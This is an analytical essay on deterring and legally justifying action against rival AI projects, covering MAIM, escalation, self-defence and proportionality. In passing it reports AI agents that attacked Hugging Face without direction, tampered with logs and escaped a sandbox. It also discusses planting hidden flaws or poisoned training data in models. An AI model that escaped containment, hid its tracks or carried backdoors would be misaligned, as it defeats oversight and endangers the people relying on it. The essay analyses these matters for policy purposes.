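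Control over hardware gives states more power over the training of AI models than over their use. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, so the states that supply or host the chips can intervene before the model exists. But a capable published model can run on a single server with a few chips, and companies have already sold millions of such chips. Somebody who wants to run thousands of agents at once will probably have to rent capacity, and the cloud company may notice. Control over hardware can therefore limit the size of an attack more easily than it can prevent one.

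Governments can also give this leverage away. Christakis quotes a former American official who found it "absurd" that the United States let China buy advanced chips while barring Canadians from a leading model. If remote access to chips is not an export, as the Commerce Department long held, a foreign laboratory can rent access to chips that it could not legally import.

Most countries have little of this leverage. The French council thinks data centres in France might help the country in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent another cut-off. A host state can shut down servers on its territory but cannot make a foreign company keep running its model on them.

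## Deterrence: whether threats work when capabilities are unknown

A government with no legal authority over a foreign AI laboratory can still threaten the state that hosts it. Nuclear powers have long relied on threats to prevent attacks they could not physically block. Some strategists now want to use threats to stop a rival from building an AI system that could dominate everyone else.

Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt an actor after it does something, for example by imposing economic sanctions after an invasion. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, for example by arming the country that expects to be invaded. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory during the Cold War. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises what Schelling thought a threat needs, including four main conditions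 for punishment.

- The defender can identify the actor.
- The actor knows where the line is, so it can tell which acts will bring a response.
- The threat is credible, meaning the actor believes that the defender is able and willing to carry it out.
- The actor expects the defender to leave it alone if it holds back.

Denial is less demanding. A good lock stops a burglar even if the owner has no idea who he is.

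### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 from an attack and to lose 50 if the defender identifies and punishes it. If p is the chance of punishment, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 − 50p, which falls below zero once p exceeds 20 percent. If estimates of p run from 5 to 60 percent, the expected payoff could be anywhere from +7.5 to −20, and neither side knows whether the threat will deter the attack.

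Whether a threat deters depends on the attacker's estimate of p, which the defender cannot see. A defender who puts p at 60 percent may feel safe while an attacker who puts it at 5 percent prepares to strike. Harsher threats are a poor remedy, because the punishment would have to exceed 200 to deter this attacker, and few people would believe a threat that far out of proportion to the attack.

The fourth condition also changes the result. If the attacker thinks it has a 15 percent chance of being punished even if it does nothing, p has to exceed 35 percent before holding back is the better choice. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its laboratories anyway has less reason to restrain those laboratories.

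### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it is complete.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear a state's project to build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether the project succeeds or fails. The state could use the AI to impose its will on everyone, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Rivals would therefore escalate in stages, starting with spying and moving to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. After that would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile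 strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary.

They believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they want states to preserve it. States would agree on the ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, let rivals inspect them, and avoid fortifying them. The last measure copies the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

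The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them (a clear line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules) and that the other three are in doubt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that this is the wrong test because MAIM threatens to act first rather than retaliate, so it does not depend on working out who struck.

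Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require attribution, since a saboteur knows whose project it is attacking, and a laboratory can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But a saboteur who acts first must choose when to act, which makes it more important where the line for sabotage is and whether rivals can see it being crossed. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to detect and sabotage a bid for dominance, on their preferring sabotage to waiting, and on both sides being able to contain what follows.

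### Seeing a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, quotes Hendrycks as saying that a recursion would involve thousands of AIs, probably take months, and be discernible from outside.

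MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor this line. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more, so a state could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming would also be better at AI research, so a project can approach the line without aiming for it. If the last stage is fast, rivals may have no time to respond. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

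Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

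Those examples are weaker than they look, because everyone can recognise a blackout or a foreign jet overhead and only the response is in doubt. With an intelligence recursion, other states may not know whether the act has happened. The record from 2026 also suggests that detection could be slow, since outsiders took most of a year to notice the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Spies may have known sooner, since Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Spying would show a rival what researchers believe, but researchers often don't know what their next model will be able to do. The premise is therefore fairly safe for buildings, chips and large training runs, but much less safe for capabilities. MIRI would set the line earlier, at chip-making or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could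 see those, but stopping there would also delay many of AI's benefits.

### Sabotaging the project

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved model. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be of different makes and spread across many sites, and operators can cut the power before an attack spreads. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample.

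In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr makes the related objection that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the targets are more fragile than this. Data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Delaney describes a cheaper attack, in which a saboteur plants a hidden flaw in a model during training, or merely claims to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for anything military.

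The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would succeed. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state that stops voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that is attacked, since it loses the project either way. If so, in the earlier arithmetic, the threat adds almost nothing to what a state loses by racing, and the state might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

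Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state would have to give up only the most dangerous AI methods. It could keep its ordinary projects if it avoided a recursion, while a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection. This answer depends on the premise about visibility, because it works only if rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary development.

Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for ordinary failure. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early attacks can show a state that it has crossed a line. But if engineers mistake an attack for a software bug, it slows the project without showing their government anything.

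### Attacking or waiting

A state would attack only if it expected waiting to be worse than attacking. Wildeford and Delaney, who estimated at the time that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, gave several reasons to doubt that waiting would be worse. The gap might stay small, China could probably steal the leading models, and nuclear weapons might protect a state that had fallen behind.

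The political scientist James Fearon discusses nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House. He argues that even a very capable AI could not give a state high confidence of destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the actual strike. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in by sea.

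AI may even make weapons harder to find. Lonergan reports that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective and so preserving nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list the machine among possible superweapons, because it could hide a state's intentions and capabilities. Geist's view supports Fearon's on submarines and mobile launchers, but is hard to reconcile with the undersea sensing example in OpenAI's paper. Better deception would also make MAIM harder to operate, since a state that can hide missiles better may also be better at hiding a data centre.

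In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China may be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then take what it can through espionage and try to apply the technology better. Mazarr adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which practical use matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer absolute power.

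Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If automated research ran ten times as fast as research does now, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of progress at today's pace. They also expect opinions to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Mueller, though a critic of MAIM, gives them some support here. He points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a frightened government could attack even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

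Delaney put numbers on the whole dispute, with the United States in the lead and China behind.

1. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
2. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If that happened, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

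The product of these figures is about 25 percent, but it is sensitive to small disagreements. Raising each figure by 15 points gives 48 percent, and lowering each by 15 points gives 11 percent. An American president would have trouble basing a policy on any of these numbers, and a Chinese leader trying to guess which one the president believed would be in a worse position.

### Containing the escalation

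The threat of retaliation can in turn deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation, harden its data centres and conceal its progress, although they call this risky.

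Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the escalation ladder to keep a conflict limited. A state that begins with small attacks gives its rival time to negotiate. Delaney thinks starting small could also show that China was serious, since Washington has seen many Chinese "final warnings" come to nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. That legal claim depends heavily on how certain and how near the danger is.

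Mazarr expects instability rather than controlled escalation, with each side watching the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and committed to attack on ambiguous evidence. He quotes the earlier RAND commentary's phrase for the result, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which removed the incentive to strike first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal response.

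Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. This is largely true, and their measures for communication and inspection would probably help in any version of the race. But neither point justifies the threat. A government can talk to its rival about AI without threatening to sabotage the rival's laboratories, and once it has made that threat, it must act or lose face when an ambiguous report arrives.

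Mazarr would replace the threat with formal commitments by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI, together with better intelligence and much stronger defences. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan also assumes gradual progress, although he argues that the defences would absorb some of the shock if that assumption proved wrong.

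### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

Much of this argument depends on how quickly capability turns into power. To examine this, Pruet and colleagues consider two nations, one permanently behind the other in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the laggard can attack the leader's AI or wait.

If capabilities improve gradually with more computing power, the laggard has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If they improve abruptly, waiting could bring a worse loss than war would, so attacking early becomes tempting. Uneven or "spiky" progress, in which AI becomes extraordinary in a few areas such as hacking, falls between these cases. In every case, the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is also very valuable in peacetime.

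To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack causes the laggard a loss of 30 and has an even chance of stopping the leader. Let L be the laggard's loss if the leader gains a military advantage from its AI, and let q be the chance of this happening if the laggard doesn't attack. The laggard's expected loss is qL if it waits and 30 plus half of qL if it attacks, so attacking is better only if qL is more than 60.

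| Pattern of progress | Laggard's loss, L | Attacking beats waiting if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 20 | Never |
| Uneven | 80 | 75% |
| Abrupt | 200 | 30% |

The uneven case is the least predictable, because L depends on which ability arrives first. The laggard might lose some secure networks to an AI that is very good at writing malware, but one that is very good at finding submarines could threaten the laggard's survival. The laggard would then behave as in the abrupt case.

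Pruet and colleagues also explain how a steady rise in ability could have sudden effects. Some military moves, such as shifting supply lines, look attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead to see the trap. If the trap appears only at the tenth step, a planner who looks nine steps ahead falls into it and one who looks ten steps ahead does not. A small advantage in planning could therefore give one side a class of operations that the other cannot recognise in time.

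The evidence from 2026 does not settle which pattern applies. Progress in hacking fits the uneven pattern, but the faster fall in pretraining loss makes the abrupt pattern somewhat more plausible. A laggard therefore also has to guess which pattern applies before it can estimate q.

### Whether uncertainty keeps the peace

Uncertainty might still improve security. Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that states will remain uncertain about AI for a long time and that this should make them cautious. They cannot know what the next models will do, what a rival has built or stolen, or whether their own systems are secure. The Volt Typhoon intruders, for example, spent years inside American infrastructure before anyone found them. Weapons also tend to perform unpredictably in their first war. No state can therefore be confident of winning an AI race, and each should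 prefer arrangements that leave everyone reasonably safe.

Others think the same uncertainty makes attack more likely. Pruet and colleagues argue that preventive war looks more attractive to a state that cannot be sure it will have time to respond to a rival's breakthrough. Sarah Kreps, in the essay collection with Fearon and Mueller, considers the long, uncertain period before very advanced AI more dangerous than its arrival. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving quickly and letting rivals observe the progress. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed makes companies neglect safety and security.

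Drexler and his opponents are mostly describing different decisions. A leader considering a bid for dominance needs to be fairly sure of success, because failure could mean war, so doubt deters it. A laggard that fears for its survival may attack on a modest probability, so doubt deters it much less. Suppose estimates of q run from 5 to 60 percent. With the numbers in the table, the laggard waits at every estimate in that range if progress is gradual or uneven, because it could survive being wrong. If progress is abrupt, it attacks at any estimate above 30 percent.

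Drexler himself warns that a side that believed it was losing might turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones, so "escaping from AI uncertainties" could itself bring disaster. One convincing intelligence report that a side was losing could therefore end the stability he describes. This danger also complicates Kreps's remedy, because openness reassures rivals who are nearly level but may alarm one that learns it is far behind.

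History offers some evidence of restraint between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. States that have bombed nuclear facilities, such as Israel in Iraq in 1981 and the United States in Iran in 2025, chose countries without nuclear weapons. There are few such cases, but they suggest that fear of retaliation has restrained governments more than doubt about the target has. A nuclear-armed laggard may also worry its rivals more than a weaker one, because it can act on its fears.

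### Deterring use instead of development

Lonergan warns against asking whether AI helps or harms deterrence in general, because armies use it for many purposes, from logistics to drones to advising commanders. Faster analysis might help a state understand its rival. Faster weapons might make a threat more believable, but they could also weaken the assurance that the state will hold back if its rival complies, if the rival doubts that anyone could call the weapons off in time.

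She separates deterring the development of an AI capability from deterring its use, and considers development much harder to deter. A state can hardly prohibit a capability that it cannot yet describe, and threats are less effective the greater the expected advantage. A state might still have some effect by threatening what development requires, such as energy supplies, data centres and access to chips.

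Threats against use can be more specific. Cyber conflict suggests this, since the great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring particular attacks. A government could threaten to respond to any attack that disables its hospitals or its nuclear command system, whatever tools the attacker used. Because visible damage would trigger the response, nobody would have to know what a model can do. This would not help against a first strike that left the victim unable to respond, but for most lesser attacks it requires much less intelligence gathering than MAIM does.

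### Companies and agents that nobody directed

MAIM also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney admits that this describes China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the main decisions. If China threatens Washington over an American model, Washington has to restrain the company that makes it, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed that Washington's legal tools are poorly suited to that task. MIRI adds that a government may let its companies race because it fears losing its best chance of winning. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an advanced AI built by a private American laboratory.

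Lonergan observes that a state may have to deter the companies themselves. They are easier to identify than hackers and have revenue, customers and executives to protect. The EU, for instance, can threaten to restrict their sales. But a company's interests differ somewhat from its government's. It may discount a threat that would affect its competitors equally, or expect its government to absorb the consequences.

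Deterrence is harder when AI agents attack without anyone directing them to. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody weighed the gain from the attack against the chance of punishment. A threat could have influenced only the company's earlier decisions about how to contain its tests and when to stop them. Such threats are still worth making, usually through liability law and regulation, but they deter carelessness by developers and have no direct effect on the agents. Threatening the agents directly looks unpromising, because some of them tried to tamper with logs, and agents that took the risk of discovery seriously might hide better.

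Denial works even when the defender does not know who is attacking, because a well-defended network resists a foreign army, a criminal gang and a runaway test in much the same way. Denial also makes punishment more effective. In the first example, the chance of punishment had to exceed 20 percent to deter the attacker. If good defences cut the attacker's chance of success to one in five, its expected gain falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold drops to 4 percent. That is below the range of estimates from 5 to 60 percent, so the threat now works on every attacker in the range, even though their estimates still differ and the defender has no better information about them.

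It is unclear whether defenders can achieve this. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would affect each. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while an attacker can choose when to strike and may need to succeed only once. Lohn found no single answer for the whole field.

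Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the target. Large banks and technology companies can pay for skilled security teams around the clock, but smaller organisations cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws, because operators cannot shut them down for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. AI that finds flaws quickly helps a company that can fix them the same day, but it may help attackers more when the target is a water utility that has to wait until next year to make repairs.

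Denial also conflicts with MAIM on laboratory security. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states, but they also want companies to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing their models. Keeping a laboratory vulnerable to Chinese intelligence but secure against a well-funded gang would be difficult, particularly if AI gives the gang some of the skills of an intelligence service. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

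MAIM's supporters oppose building fortified laboratories because a rival could reasonably see them as preparation for a race. Protecting the places that agents might attack hardly raises the same worry. If the United States replaces old software in its hospitals and water systems, China loses very little security, and the work is useful whoever launches the next attack.

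## Proportionality: how strong a response an uncertain threat justifies

The law limits how much harm a state may do in response to a danger. That limit usually depends on the size of the danger, which nobody knows for a model that has not been trained yet. This is a problem for measures that harm someone, such as sabotaging a laboratory or ordering a company to delay a model. A government rarely has to defend replacing a hospital's old software as proportionate, because doing so harms nobody.

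### Four rules with one name

Lawyers use "proportionality" for four different rules.

| Rule | What the state weighs | What it weighs this against | When that second thing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in self-defence | The force it uses | The force needed to end an armed attack | Now or imminently |
| Civilian harm in war | Expected harm to civilians and their property | The concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates | In the future, as predicted |
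| Countermeasures | The effects of its own breach of an obligation | The injury it has suffered | In the past |
| Public measures | The burden on people and companies | The benefit to a public aim such as safety | Usually in the future, as predicted |

Most lawyers judge whether force used in self-defence is proportionate by comparing it with what is needed to stop the attack, though judges also look at the attack itself. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ ruled that American attacks on Iranian platforms were a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged a US warship, partly because the mine had killed no one and nobody had established who laid it.

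The rule on civilian harm comes from Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Article 51 prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive incidental harm to civilians, and Article 57 requires planners to take precautions against such harm.

A countermeasure is a peaceful but normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty, that an injured state uses to press a wrongdoer to comply with the law. Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Applying this standard takes judgement even when the injury is complete. In a 1978 arbitration over air routes between France and the United States, the tribunal admitted that it could judge proportionality only approximately.

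Proportionality, as a test for public measures, developed in German law and then in European law. Judges ask whether a measure is suitable (it helps achieve its aim), necessary (no equally effective measure is less burdensome) and balanced (its burden is not excessive relative to its benefit).

Countermeasures require the least forecasting, because the injury has already happened. The rules on civilian harm and public measures allow a state to act on predictions, but they depend on someone being able to make a reasonable one.

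### Self-defence before an attack

Suppose a government believes that a private company in a rival country is about to train a model that could break into the government's military networks. The government's hackers take over the cooling system of the company's data centre, and thousands of chips burn out before training starts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage of roughly this kind under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This much destruction probably counts as a use of force, so the government needs a legal ground for it.

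*Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) sets out the UN Charter's two main provisions on the use of force. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Consent or the Security Council's authorisation can also make force lawful, but a saboteur acting alone has neither.

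Nobody has attacked the government in this example. Many states accept that a state may use force shortly before it would be attacked, and they usually trace that right to the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed a steamer that was carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

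The American and British governments now interpret imminence less strictly and would let a state use its last good chance to prevent an attack, but somebody must still be planning one. Middle East Eye, in an article on the 2026 strikes on Iran, describes the requirement as clear evidence of an intention to strike and a narrow window in which to act. The government in the example has no such evidence. Its rival may not have decided how to use the model, and nobody yet knows whether the model will be able to break into anything. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* and concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

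The government may instead fear an accident. A model that escapes its developer could do as much damage as an army, but an unintended escape is hard to describe as an armed attack by the developer's country.

Iran's nuclear programme is a useful comparison because its danger was much easier to measure than that of AI. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States followed nine days later. Both told the United Nations that they were acting in self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) rejects that justification, and the law professor Marko Milanovic called Israel's operation almost certainly illegal within hours, according to Just Security. After the two countries attacked again in February 2026, Just Security described a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that the attacks had exceeded the right of self-defence. Milanovic pointed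 out that Iran had not yet built a nuclear weapon, and that nobody had shown its leaders would use one against Israel or the United States.

*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) calls the legal consensus an echo chamber and defends the strikes as lawful. Some Western governments had also reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence in 2025, so that consensus may restrain states less than it appears to. Still, inspectors had measured Iran's uranium, and physicists know what a bomb made from it would do. If that evidence was not enough to justify the strikes, a forecast about a model that has not yet been trained is a much weaker basis for using force.

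The best argument for relaxing the rule is that waiting for certainty could leave a state unable to defend itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how superintelligence might arise very quickly and give one country a decisive advantage, although it also reports Fearon's doubts about this. It adds that assessments of AI's abilities are often wrong. Under a relaxed rule, a government with a high estimate of those abilities could attack and call it self-defence. The country it attacked, with a lower estimate, would see an unprovoked armed attack and also claim self-defence.

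*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would treat unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring a forecast of the threat. Any party could then take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These would have to be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort after steps such as sanctions. The attacker would publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

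Like the EU's training threshold, the presumption does not require a forecast, but its legal basis is weak. The drafters rely on the Charter's right of self-defence and would allow attacks on countries outside the treaty. But a treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined it, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Parties could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. Even then, the council that reviews each action would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself.

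### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A government that cannot claim self-defence might call its sabotage a countermeasure. Countermeasures may not involve force, which rules out burning the chips. Even having hackers lock the company out of its computers for a month would require an earlier wrongful act by the rival state. Training a powerful model breaks no general rule of international law, and Corn and Jensen add that AI research does not usually amount to unlawful intervention in another country's affairs. Without a wrongful act and a resulting injury, there is nothing to which even a mild countermeasure could be proportionate.

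A government would have a better case for responding if its rival had broken a treaty on training limits, or had failed in its duty of due diligence while a company's agents damaged the government's hospitals. The government would normally have to offer to negotiate and ask the rival to put things right. It should choose reversible measures where it can. Its response would have to be commensurate with the breach and the damage to the hospitals, with nothing added for what the next model might do.

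The plea of necessity looks more promising, because it doesn't require an earlier wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the state making the plea must not have contributed to the situation.

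The leading case, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), concerned an environmental forecast. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing for Budapest's drinking water and for wildlife along the river. Both sides gave the International Court of Justice extensive scientific evidence, and the judges decided the case without choosing between the experts. They held that the dangers were long-term and uncertain, and therefore not imminent. They accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary also had other ways to protect itself, such as treating the river water, even though these cost more.

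In a June 1989 document put before the Court, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences wrote that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were finished. Hungary would therefore have had to complete the project to get the evidence for stopping it. AI regulators face a similar problem, because the best evidence of what a model can do comes from training and testing it.

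The Commission's commentary allows states some doubt about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, Britain tried other remedies and then bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. The spill was visible to everyone, and no government protested.

A state that sabotaged the data centre would probably fail every part of the necessity test. The peril is uncertain, and sabotage is not the only response, since Rendall and colleagues recommend safety work that a country can do alone or with its rivals. If the state is racing to build the same kind of model, it has arguably contributed to the danger. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so a state with no right to use force could not rely on necessity to justify a serious armed attack.

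### Sabotage without destruction

Corn and Jensen are more permissive about corrupting a model's training data. They think such an operation would rarely count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if the saboteur meant to coerce the other state in matters that are its own to decide. Whether the data is private or public might affect which matters are involved, but makes little difference to whether the act is coercive. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might break no rule of international law, although they do not recommend one.

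France regards cyber operations that produce effects on its territory as violations of its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that a separate rule against violating sovereignty exists. If Corn and Jensen are right, sabotaging training data breaks no obligation, so the saboteur needs no excuse and, oddly, no rule of proportionality limits the damage. Yet the effects of bad training data are hard to predict. It might weaken a model, as the saboteur intends, or leave a hidden fault in a model that hospitals later use.

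### Uncertain targets and unpredictable weapons in war

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third site, in Bahrain, was damaged. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that this was believed to be the first direct military attack on an American hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. Customers lost access to services such as banking and food delivery, and the sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

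Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains why proportionality is only part of the legal test. An attacker must first show that a building is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that damaging it offers a definite advantage. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television claimed that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy, but Iran had to establish that role before it attacked.

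When a data centre serves both an army and civilians, lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian servers counts against an attack on it. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count that loss. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. On either view, the military advantage of the attack may be small if the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere.

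These rules would protect the data centre in the earlier example even if the two countries were at war. Planned military use can make a building a lawful target only if the attacker has good evidence of the plan. An army's possible interest in a commercial model that does not yet exist is too speculative to justify an attack.

The uncertainty may be about the weapon rather than the threat. For example, a commander might want to release AI agents into an enemy's supply network to disable the computers at one depot. In tests, the agents spread beyond the network to civilian systems in three runs out of 100. If the real network resembles the test network, the commander can use that rate to estimate the harm to civilians and weigh it against the value of disabling the depot. Otherwise, the rate may be a very poor guide to the harm.

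Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the proportionality of an attack depends on the civilian harm it "may be expected" to cause. A commander cannot meet this standard by avoiding information. In *Galić* (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available. Planners must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm will be excessive, which is impossible if they cannot watch or stop their agents. Article 51 also prohibits weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

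A commander can sometimes limit a weapon's effects without predicting its behaviour. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, far beyond its target, but its designers had programmed it to do physical damage only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and to stop spreading on a fixed date. NotPetya had no comparable limits and disrupted companies around the world. A commander can estimate the worst case for an agent with a list of permitted machines, an end time and a reliable off switch. If the agent might get around those limits, as OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, the commander cannot make that estimate and should not release the agent into any network connected to civilian systems.

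### The price of delaying a model

Most governments will more often have to decide whether to make a company wait. To use invented numbers, suppose that delaying a model for a year costs $1 billion and might avert a loss of $100 billion. The delay is worth its cost if

reduction in the probability of loss × $100 billion > $1 billion

so it has to cut the probability by more than one percentage point, for example from 3 percent to less than 2. Now suppose that experts' estimates of the reduction run from 0.01 to 10 points.

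| Reduction in the probability of loss | Expected loss averted | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $10 million | −$990 million |
| 0.3 points | $300 million | −$700 million |
| 1 point | $1 billion | 0 |
| 10 points | $10 billion | +$9 billion |

Averaging the experts' estimates does not settle whether to delay or release, because the answer depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 5 points, which favours delay. The geometric average, which forecasters often use when estimates differ by large factors, is about 0.3 points, which favours release. The law does not specify which to use.

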